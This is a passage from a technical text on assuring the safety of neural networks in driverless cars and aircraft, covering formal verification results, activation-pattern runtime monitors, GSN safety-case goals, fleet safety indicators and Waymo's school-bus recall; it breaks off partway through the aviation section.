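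| Network | Highest leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left (m/s) | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.688 | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.467 | 549.1 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.109 | 28.2 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.959 | 645.9 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.728 | 13,351.2 s |
| 4 × 60 | Not found | Time-out |
| 4 × 60, proving a limit only | Never above 3 | 11,059.8 s |

For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum velocity, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. Proving a limit can be easier because the solver can discard a group of cases once it has shown that none of them exceeds the limit, whereas to find the maximum it has to keep narrowing the range of possible values. Run time also depends on factors other than network size, since the 4 × 25 network took far less time than the 4 × 20 one.

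Only some of the networks satisfied the rule, although all were trained on the same data. Cheng and colleagues don't state the limit they applied. All the networks in the table meet a limit of 3 m/s, but only the first two are known to meet a limit of 1 m/s. Developers should therefore derive the limit from the vehicle's safety requirements before they see the results, and repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

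A limit of 3 m/s gives little protection. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, are 1.7 metres apart, so one moving sideways at 3 m/s would hit the other in less than 0.6 seconds. The rule also covers only the mean. If a network gave equal probability to moving left at 4 m/s and right at 4 m/s, the mean would be zero, which satisfies the rule. The proof is therefore useful only if the software that steers the car uses the mean.

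### Choosing a vehicle that does not exist

The second example, from *nn-dependability-kit*, is a network for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One module finds vehicles in the camera image and puts a box around each, and another finds the lane. The network to be verified uses this information to choose which vehicle to follow, or indicates that there is none.

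The network has a fixed number of input slots for boxes, ten in the example. If the camera shows eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network must never choose either. Engineers give the verifier the permitted range of each input, the constraint that slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the forbidden result, which is the network choosing either of those slots. The verifier then searches for an input that leads to the forbidden result.

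Cheng and colleagues show how to set up this check but do not report its result. A proof would cover only scenes with those two slots empty, so engineers would have to repeat it for other numbers of vehicles. It also would not show that the network chooses the right vehicle, or that the camera module has found every vehicle, because a motorcycle that the module missed would not be in any slot.

A few lines of ordinary code could enforce this rule by rejecting any choice of an empty slot, and similar code could cap the leftward velocity at 3 m/s. Such code is much easier to verify than a network, but it still needs a sensible fallback for when it rejects the network's answer. A proof that the network never breaks the rule removes the need for that fallback.

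### There is no formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could state both rules because the inputs had a clear meaning, such as "slot 9 is empty". The taxi's pedestrian detector receives only pixels. Nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

Proving that a network detects pedestrians would require a formal definition of a pedestrian. The usual substitute is to take an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's output. This proof covers only images almost identical to the labelled one, and pedestrians on the road will look different. It also does not show that the output is correct, since a network that never reports a pedestrian is stable too.

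Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess calculate a broader measure, the largest total change to the input that a network can tolerate for any input it classifies with enough confidence. They suggest using this number as an agreement between the designers of the sensor and the network, because it gives the largest sensor error the network can accept. But the measure also covers meaningless patterns of pixels, and the network's original classification may still be wrong.

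Ghalan and colleagues object that a range of pixel changes wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take. They therefore verified their steering networks only on blends of clear and disturbed images, where a single number sets the strength of the disturbance. The verifier covered every strength at 133 places along the city road in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

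The verifier's results matched the simulated drives in ten of twelve combinations of network, road and disturbance. In the other two, the network trained in all conditions stayed in its lane on the city road in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The network's steering error could exceed the limit by about 20 percent if the strength of the disturbance varied from place to place in an unfavourable pattern, and none of the drives had included such a pattern.

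The proof has a serious gap because it limits only the average steering error over the whole lap. If a disturbance turned the steering from straight ahead to full lock at one of the 133 places, the average would rise by 1/133 of full lock, or 0.0075, which is less than the limit of 0.0120. Errors to the left and right also cancel out, even if they occur far apart. An average over a few seconds of driving would be a better measure of whether the car stays in its lane.

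Engineers can also verify an image network together with a second network that generates its images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test problem of this kind. The generator receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance. This gives the input range a clear meaning, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and real vehicles may look different.

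### Checking only the last layers

Full verification of a large network can take too long, so the nn-dependability-kit analyses only part of it. Sahu and colleagues explain that engineers select a layer and give the tool a range of values for each neuron in that layer. The tool then checks whether any values in those ranges can lead to a forbidden output.

Limiting the proof to chosen ranges of values inside the network weakens the guarantee. If the engineers take the ranges from the training images, a new image may produce values outside them, and the proof won't cover that image. If they make the ranges wide enough for every possible image, the ranges will also include combinations of values that no image produces, and the verifier may report failures that can't happen.

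Even with good ranges, the proof doesn't cover the earlier layers. If engineers prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever certain neurons are strongly active, they still need evidence from tests that a person in a dark coat strongly activates those neurons.

### How far verification has scaled

Estimates of how large a network verifiers can handle differ widely. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit at a few hundred neurons, while the networks that generate paths for robots often contain millions. Yet in the 2026 competition, verifiers proved properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

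The size of the input range explains much of the difference. A small change to one image leaves most neurons in the same on or off state, so the verifier has few cases to check, even in a huge network. The motorway proof, by contrast, covered a wide range of traffic situations. Nath and colleagues wanted to prove that a robot stays safe over time, which requires tracking how each action affects the next input.

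The competition has run every year since 2020 and is a good public measure of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 sets of problems in 2025, and the number grew to 30 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on six sets, including one from outside the main track (cruise control).

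| Problem set | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated pictures | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classification | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

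The aircraft networks have only 300 neurons each, but when researchers first tried to verify them, checks of some properties took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

The object detector is the most similar to the taxi's. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the same object after any small change to the image. However, the organisers' version uses a much smaller network than the original detector, and a pedestrian 40 metres away would be tiny in a 52 × 52 image of a street.

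The traffic sign results show that a verifier can be useful even when it does not prove that a network is robust. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95 percent of German test signs, but the verifier found small image changes that altered the answer in 36 of 45 problems. Each counterexample is an image that the developers can inspect.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove 66.0 percent stable and correct. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove only 35.5 percent stable and correct.

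Nath and colleagues verify a small network instead of the large one that generates a robot's paths. They train the small network to follow paths from the large one, then verify it together with the robot's motion. The robot then uses the verified paths. A similar design could help with a driverless car, but the proof would still depend on the car locating pedestrians correctly.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

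Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is much harder to check, and verifiers are complicated programs. In the 2026 competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such errors.

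The competition can't catch every false proof. On one set of 200 problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner proved 123. The organisers recorded no errors for ACT there, but most images with known counterexamples had been removed from the set, so false proofs would be hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

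Another problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a real computer rounds each result. In the cruise-control set, the winner proved 34 of the 50 properties and two other tools each refuted 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample, probably because the organisers also gave full points for counterexamples that came within 0.0001 of breaking the rule. Developers can reduce the risk from rounding by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 2.9 m/s for a claim of 3 m/s.

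### What a proof supports in a GSN diagram

In the nn-dependability-kit diagram, formal verification supports only a general goal, that the network's behaviour matches a formal specification. A safety case should name the exact property instead. For the largest motorway network, this part of the diagram could be:

- **Goal G1:** When a vehicle is on the left, the network never suggests a mean leftward velocity above 3 m/s.
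  - **Context C1:** The range of each input, and the input values that mean "a vehicle is on the left".
  - **Context C2:** The version of the trained network.
  - **Solution Sn1:** The verification report.

G1 is a claim about the network's calculations. To argue that the car won't steer into a vehicle on its left, the developers also need these goals:

- **Goal G2:** The perception system reports vehicles on the left reliably enough.
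- **Goal G3:** The inputs stay within the verified range while the car drives.
- **Goal G4:** The car's computer reproduces the verified network's outputs closely enough.
- **Goal G5:** The rest of the vehicle prevents a suggestion of up to 3 m/s from causing a collision.

A gap of 1.7 metres would make G5 very hard to support, so the developers would probably have to prove a lower limit. Doubts about the verifier belong in the confidence argument, at the link between G1 and Sn1. Evidence there could include a second proof from an independently written verifier and the original verifier's results on problems with known answers.

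For the taxi's pedestrian detector, a proof could support a narrow goal such as "On these 500 labelled images, no change of one brightness step per pixel makes the network miss the pedestrian." Such a proof is useful evidence about camera noise, but it can't replace the encounters needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

A time-out is not evidence for or against the goal, so the developers should leave the goal undeveloped or find other evidence. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the goal is false as written. The developers can then retrain the network, add code that blocks the dangerous output, or narrow the input range, though narrowing the range makes G3 harder to support.

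## Monitoring the network in use and updating the case

The safety case needs evidence from operation because test results and proofs apply to the network as it was before release. Nobody labels an automated taxi's camera images as it drives, so if the pedestrian detector misses someone, nothing in the car marks the output as wrong. Streets also change, for example when a city allows rental scooters, and developers replace the network with retrained versions.

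A car can check the outputs of some networks shortly after they are made. If a network predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, the car can compare the prediction with the cyclist's real position three seconds later. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses a series of errors from such comparisons to detect that a prediction network has become unreliable. Engineers can tune this method to detect problems sooner, but false alarms then become more frequent. For a pedestrian detector, the right answer often comes too late to prevent a collision, so engineers add a runtime monitor that checks for indirect signs that an output is wrong.

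### Recording which neurons are on

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced the monitor used in the nn-dependability-kit. The monitor relies on the tendency of similar images to activate the same neurons.

1. After training, engineers choose a layer of ReLU neurons close to the output, where neurons generally respond to high-level features.
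2. They run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they record which neurons in the layer are on (1) or off (0). Each class, such as "pedestrian", gets its own set of patterns.
3. They store each set in a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes/no checks on one neuron after another.
4. They enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most a chosen number of neurons. The number of differing neurons is the Hamming distance.
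5. On the road, the monitor looks up each new pattern in the set for the class that the network chose, and warns if the pattern is missing.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the training images of pedestrians produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101. The diagram must check that neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. It can skip neuron 4 because both values occurred.

| New pattern | Distance to the nearest stored pattern | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
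|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| 1111 | 1 | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| 0111 | 2 | Warning | Warning | No warning |
| 0011 | 3 | Warning | Warning | Warning |

Of the 16 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 2 with a limit of 0, 8 with a limit of 1 and 14 with a limit of 2. With a limit of 3, it would accept all 16 and never warn. Engineers choose the limit using labelled images kept out of training. They raise it until a reasonable share of the warnings coincide with real errors.

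A lookup needs at most one check per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers engineers monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the chosen class. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes other versions that store each neuron's lowest and highest values instead of whether it was on or off. Which layer to monitor is an open question, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023).

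### How many errors the monitors catch

Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on a network that misclassifies 1.19 percent of handwritten digits, or 119 in 10,000 images. With a distance limit of 2, the published rates imply 60 warnings. Of these, 19 point to real errors, so the monitor misses the other 100 errors. With a limit of 0, it catches 82 errors but gives 766 warnings.

On German traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign. With a limit of 0, it flagged 33 percent of the images, which is far too many for a network that is wrong about 3 percent of the time. With a limit of 3, it flagged 4.6 percent, and the network had misclassified more than half of those. They also tried the method on a network that selects the vehicle ahead on a highway, but gave no figures for it.

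Newer methods have the same trade-off. A nearest-neighbour monitor compares the neuron values for a new image with the most similar ones from training. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested one on four collections of inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied a problem closer to the taxi's. Their monitor uses neuron values from a laser-based detector and warns if the detector has probably missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead.

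| Monitor | What it should catch | Share caught | False alarms on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns, limit 0 | Misread digits | 69% | 6.9% |
| Activation patterns, limit 1 | Misread digits | 37% | 1.6% |
| Activation patterns, limit 2 | Misread digits | 16% | 0.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Unfamiliar photographs | 46% on average (24–88%) | 5% |
| TRIM | Scans with a missed road user | 50% | 24% |
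| TRIM | Scans with a missed road user | 95% | 76% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table, but the results show how hard it is to detect missed objects. At the last setting, TRIM would warn on almost four-fifths of all scans. Using several scans in a row instead of one helped only a little. Yatbaz and colleagues offer TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

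They also found that the detector's own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the detector assigns very high confidence to at least one of them. The most helpful neuron values came from early and middle layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues had chosen a late one.

Published scores can also overstate how well a monitor works. In the standard benchmark for object detectors, the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different data sets. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) warns that a method can score well on it by using shortcuts instead of recognising unfamiliar objects. The taxi's developers would therefore need to test a monitor on missed pedestrians from their own streets.

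The false-alarm rate is easier to control. If the monitor compares each new image with 999 familiar ones and warns only when at most nine of those look stranger, it will flag no more than 1 percent of familiar images. This guarantee holds only if the images on the road resemble the 999, and it does not limit how many errors the monitor misses.

### What a warning means and what the taxi does next

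A warning from the activation monitor means that no correctly classified training image of the same class produced a pattern within the chosen distance of the current one. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is certain, not just probable, and expect it to make the monitor easier to certify. But the safety case needs claims about errors, and a warning establishes only that the pattern is unlike those from the training data.

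Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three problems that researchers often mix up.

| Problem | Example for the taxi | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the operational design domain | Ice on the road | Sensor readings against written rules |
| An input unlike the training data | A pedestrian in a carnival costume | The image's properties against those of the training images |
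| A wrong output, even for a familiar input | An ordinary pedestrian whom the network misses | Unusual neuron values or inconsistent outputs |

Unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, because a network may detect the person in the costume and miss the ordinary pedestrian. The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that the output is right, as the 100 undetected digit errors show. Warnings are still useful because a network can report very high confidence on unfamiliar images, as the one in the retinal-image project did.

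Missed pedestrians are particularly difficult to monitor, because a monitor that examines each detected object cannot examine a pedestrian the network failed to detect. Cheng and colleagues expected their method to work directly on detectors such as YOLO, which divide the image into a grid and propose objects for each cell. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that several related methods do not apply to YOLOv8, a later version, because its design offers no way to link neuron values to a single detected object.

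The taxi could respond to a warning by relying on its radar, slowing down or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. Each response takes time. At 50 km/h, for example, the taxi needs 25 metres to stop, so a warning about a pedestrian 15 metres away comes too late.

False alarms limit how strong the response can be. Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.4 percent, would mean a false alarm about every 25 seconds at ten images a second. The taxi cannot brake hard that often without endangering the cars behind it. It could wait for three warnings in a row, but would travel 2.8 metres between the first and the third. Developers should therefore measure the monitor and the response together, by how much risk they remove and how much useful driving they prevent.

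### When a second channel carries part of the claim

The taxi's developers rely on the radar to catch most of the pedestrians whom the network misses. The diagram has to show this division of the claim:

- **Goal G1:** At most 1 encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision because the taxi did not detect a pedestrian in time.
  - **Goal G2:** The network fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.
  - **Goal G3:** When the network fails, the radar detects the pedestrian in time in at least 99 of 100 cases.
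  - **Goal G4:** The taxi stops safely when only the radar detects a pedestrian.

The words "when the network fails" are essential in G3 because a radar that detects 99 percent of all pedestrians does not necessarily detect 99 percent of those the camera network misses.

Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain, where the network misses 5 percent of pedestrians and the radar misses half. Suppose their average miss rates across all weather are 1 in 1,000 for the network and 1 in 100 for the radar. Multiplying these averages gives 1 joint miss in 100,000 encounters. But if the two miss pedestrians independently within each kind of weather, heavy rain alone produces 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 joint miss in 4,000 encounters. That is 25 times the permitted rate, even though both averages match the developers' claims.

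The developers therefore have to argue for independence in the main safety argument, as a claim about the vehicle. They can show that the two channels use different physical principles and have separate computers and power supplies. They also need to count joint failures in the conditions that are hard for both. A second camera channel would be harder to defend as independent. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so that channel would probably use another network, perhaps with the same gaps in its training data.

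A monitor that reads the detector's own neurons is even less independent. It depends on the same camera, and if the early layers fail to distinguish a dark coat from the road, the later neurons may show the usual pattern for an empty street. It may also reduce failures only modestly. If it caught 69 percent of the network's misses, as in the best result on digits, and the taxi always responded in time, the failure rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200.

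### The argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) builds monitoring into the argument for a whole vehicle. Its GSN fragment relies on a "situation awareness model", the vehicle's running estimate of its surroundings, its own abilities and the uncertainty in both. The vehicle uses this model to drive cautiously enough to allow for rare events, such as an animal running into the road. A "quantitative risk norm" defines how cautious the vehicle must be by setting an acceptable frequency for each type of accident and near-accident.

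The fragment has 20 goals, including these:

- **Goal G1:** The automated driving system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - **Goal G2:** The system statistically meets the risk norm in operation.
    - **Goal G4:** The situation awareness model is reliable and accurate, and reports its uncertainty reliably.
      - **Goal G14:** Methods for detecting anomalies are adequately deployed.
    - **Goal G8:** The models are valid within the operational design domain.
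      - **Goal G19:** Operational data continuously confirm or reject the models.
      - **Goal G20:** Developers re-evaluate the models whenever the domain changes.
    - **Goal G9:** The system stays within its domain.
  - **Goal G3:** The norm covers every type of loss that can occur in the domain.

G3 avoids a weakness of hazard lists like the kettle's. Types of accident do not depend on how the system works, so G3's list can end with a category for all other losses. The list then covers every type of loss, although developers still need evidence about how often "other" losses happen.

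G14 covers monitoring of the vehicle while it drives, and G19 covers monitoring of data from the whole fleet, which developers use to correct their models between releases. Gyllenhammar and colleagues list open research problems for 11 of the 20 goals, including these two, and attach no solutions, so the fragment is a plan for what to prove. For G9, they acknowledge that some risk of leaving the domain unnoticed will always exist, so the vehicle must also recognise quickly that it has left.

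### Indicators that reopen a claim

A safety performance indicator, a concept that appears in UL 4600, is a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Loba and colleagues illustrate it with a driverless truck that must not operate in heavy snow. One goal in their diagram is that the truck determines snowfall correctly, and the indicator is the share of snowfalls that the truck fails to detect. Another goal is that the truck carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it leaves its domain, and the indicator is how often these manoeuvres succeed.

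For the taxi, the indicators could be:

| Claim | Indicator | Result that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | Failures that radar data or later images reveal | More than 10 in 10,000 encounters |
| The radar catches 99 of 100 misses | Misses shared by both channels | More than 1 in 100 of the network's misses |
| Rainy nights make up 10 percent of encounters | Their share in the trip logs | More than 10 percent |
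| The streets still resemble the training data | Warnings per 1,000 images | Twice the rate before release |

The last indicator uses warnings that may be too unreliable to act on individually, but a steady rise in these warnings could mean that the streets have changed and the network needs retraining. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for changes over several periods, because some are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are gradual, like plants growing around a farm robot.

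Raising the threshold for review reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a network that fails too often. If the taxi's network has a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters, it will still exceed 10 failures in 10,000 encounters about 42 percent of the time by chance. Raising the threshold to 16 failures cuts this to 5 percent, but a network that fails 50 percent too often would then stay below the threshold more than half the time. The lower threshold is better because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a collision.

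A large fleet can collect this evidence quickly. At one encounter per 1,000 kilometres, collecting 10,000 encounters requires 10 million kilometres of driving. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that vehicles with Waymo's system were driving about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week. At that rate, they would cover the distance in about three weeks.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Loba and colleagues want developers to find the cause. They may then recalibrate the threshold or the assumption behind it, change the structure of the argument, or change the vehicle or its domain. Recalibration is the easiest option to carry out and to misuse. Developers who relax a threshold should have to argue that the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise, the indicator will no longer test the claim.

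The vehicles also need a safe way to operate while the claim is open, and developers can temporarily narrow the domain. Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 after a series of events, until it had found and addressed the causes, according to a recall report it filed with NHTSA. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Choosing indicators still depends on judgement. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that sells GSN software, lists deriving them systematically from GSN cases as a research aim on its page *GSN with safeTbox*.

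### What a retrained network invalidates

A retrained network can have the same architecture and average score as the old one and still miss different pedestrians, so its developers have to check which parts of the safety case still hold.

| Part of the taxi's case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards, safety goals and operational design domain | Still valid if the taxi's task has not changed |
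| Requirements on the network | Still valid if the brakes, sensors and planner are the same |
| Labels and coverage of the test data | Still valid if the data are current and played no part in the retraining |
| Test results and proofs | Repeat |
| Activation monitor | Rebuild, because the stored patterns belong to the old neurons |
| "The radar catches 99 of 100 misses" | Check again, because the misses are different |
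| Failure rates from the road | Start counting again |

Gyllenhammar and colleagues want to reduce this work by separating the parts of the argument. If developers update a model of how often animals run into the road, for example, the argument about perception stays valid as long as the interfaces between the parts remain valid. This is reasonable, but an interface has to cover more than the data format. A new prediction network may output positions in the same format as the old one but make errors that the planner has never had to handle.

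### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo had a similar problem in 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The existing feature caused this behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method.

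On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case of one of its cars driving past a stopped school bus. Waymo validated a correction, installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

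The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. This contradicts any claim that the update ended the problem, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, so most incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if the rate had dropped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March.

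One later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker, whose check served as a second channel for such situations. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were boarding.

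The incident also shows why the wording of a claim matters. It contradicts the claim "The car stays stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals", on which the children's safety depends, but it would not contradict the narrower claim "The car no longer drives on because it calculates that it is blocking the bus." An indicator tied to the broader claim would count every illegal pass, whether the prediction software, the planner or a person in a remote office caused it.

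## How aviation argues for neural networks in aircraft

DO-178C depends on written requirements that engineers can trace to code, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. Aviation is working on two responses, an explicit argument built around three broad properties and a new standard for machine learning. By early December 2026, neither had produced an accepted way to approve a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

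### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop where specialists from industry and government began reducing the many objectives in aviation's software, hardware and system standards to a few general ones. They arrived at three, called the Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA report, sets them out. The wheels-up warning from the discussion of DO-178C illustrates them.

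| Property | What must be true | Wheels-up warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written record of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders need | "Warn when the aircraft is low and the gear is up" is the right rule, and nothing is missing |
| Correctness | The product does what the record says under foreseeable operating conditions | The code sounds the warning in exactly those cases |
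| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact | Leftover test code cannot silence another alarm |

The stakeholders' needs include everything that the safety assessment and the regulations demand. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

According to Holloway, a product that truly has all three properties deserves approval, but nobody has conclusively demonstrated this assumption. Developers may also assume, without having to justify it, that stakeholders know how to express what they want. The safety assessment is a separate task, as it is under DO-178C.

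The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for checking whether a product has the properties. Case studies exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments, an approach close to a safety case.

### Five misconceptions

*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, September 2025) answers five misconceptions about the properties. One is that the properties are new. Daw and Holloway reply that good standards have always tried to ensure that engineers specify a product properly, and that the product does what they specified and nothing else that is harmful.

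Another objection is that the properties are too abstract to be practical. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had concluded that they are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without further refinement. Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, five of which involve machine learning. These show that engineers can organise an argument around the properties, but none of the descriptions mentions a regulator approving a product on that basis. For a network that monitors an aircraft battery, the engineers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were not representative enough. Daw and Holloway count this in favour of the properties, since the argument exposed the gap. That is reasonable, but the white paper is still right that every project has to refine the properties.

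Daw and Holloway also argue that the properties apply outside aviation. They match Intent to the safety goals of ISO 26262, Correctness to its verification work, and Innocuity to ISO 21448. The last match is only approximate. If the taxi's detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, either the network has done its required job badly or the requirement tolerated too many misses. Neither is a case of harm caused by a superfluous part of the network. Car developers therefore cannot use compliance with ISO 21448 as a substitute for showing Innocuity.

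The applicant and the regulator must agree on what the objectives are as well as how to meet them, so treating the properties as a checklist is a fourth misconception. An established standard fixes the objectives, and the two parties only have to agree on how to meet them. Finally, a quality such as robustness is addressed under all three properties and should not be confused with the properties themselves. Under Intent, developers state how robust a network must be, and under Correctness, they test it. Under Innocuity, they argue that the system stays safe when inputs fall outside the tested range.

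### A network that steers an aircraft after landing

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply the properties to a highly critical network. Engineers at GE wrote it for the FAA, which does not treat it as policy. It describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre of the runway after touchdown, and it assumes design assurance level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

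The aircraft has cameras on its nose, left wing and right wing. Each camera feeds its own subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a network. The filter blocks images that are unlike the training data. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to determine a correction, which it sends to the autopilot. A person can override the autopilot in one version of the system but not in the other.

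Paul and colleagues used a public neural network and data set. All the images come from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna 208B with one camera on its right wing moved along a single runway. Software crops each image, divides it into 128 boxes and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons and two outputs. If the layer of 128 holds the reduced image, the network has about 2,300 parameters, which is tiny compared with the networks in driverless cars.

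The model was trained on 179,327 images and tested on 26,396. Separate networks were also trained for each kind of light. The table gives the mean squared error, which combines the errors in position and angle, for three of the five networks.

| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
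| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The study uses the network trained on all four conditions, whose error is four to six times as large at night as in the others. Because it was tested only on conditions it had trained on, its results do not show how it would handle a new one, such as fog, though Paul and colleagues take them as a sign that it generalises across lighting. The afternoon network is better evidence of how a network handles new conditions, and its error rose about twentyfold at night. An average can also hide a few very large errors, which matter most for a system at level A.

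### The failure conditions

Paul and colleagues then worked out what could go wrong at each level of the system. They rate all six conditions as catastrophic.

| Level | Failure condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot steer itself along the runway |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | It steers the wrong way |
| Perception | Loss of lateral correction data | All three subsystems stop giving estimates |
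| Perception | Hazardously misleading correction | The combined estimates are dangerously wrong |
| Network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or a similar distortion makes the network wrong |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input | The inputs have changed, for example after a sensor update, so the filter blocks them and the network gives no output |

The last row shows a drawback of the filter. Blocking an unfamiliar image prevents a misleading estimate but leaves the aircraft with no estimate. If fog affects all three cameras, all three filters may block their images at once. The filter also does not help with the known weakness at night, because night images are familiar from training.

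### The three arguments, premise by premise

The study writes its arguments in a text notation, with a claim, a justification and a list of premises. In GSN terms, the premises are in substance:

- **Goal:** The component has Intent.
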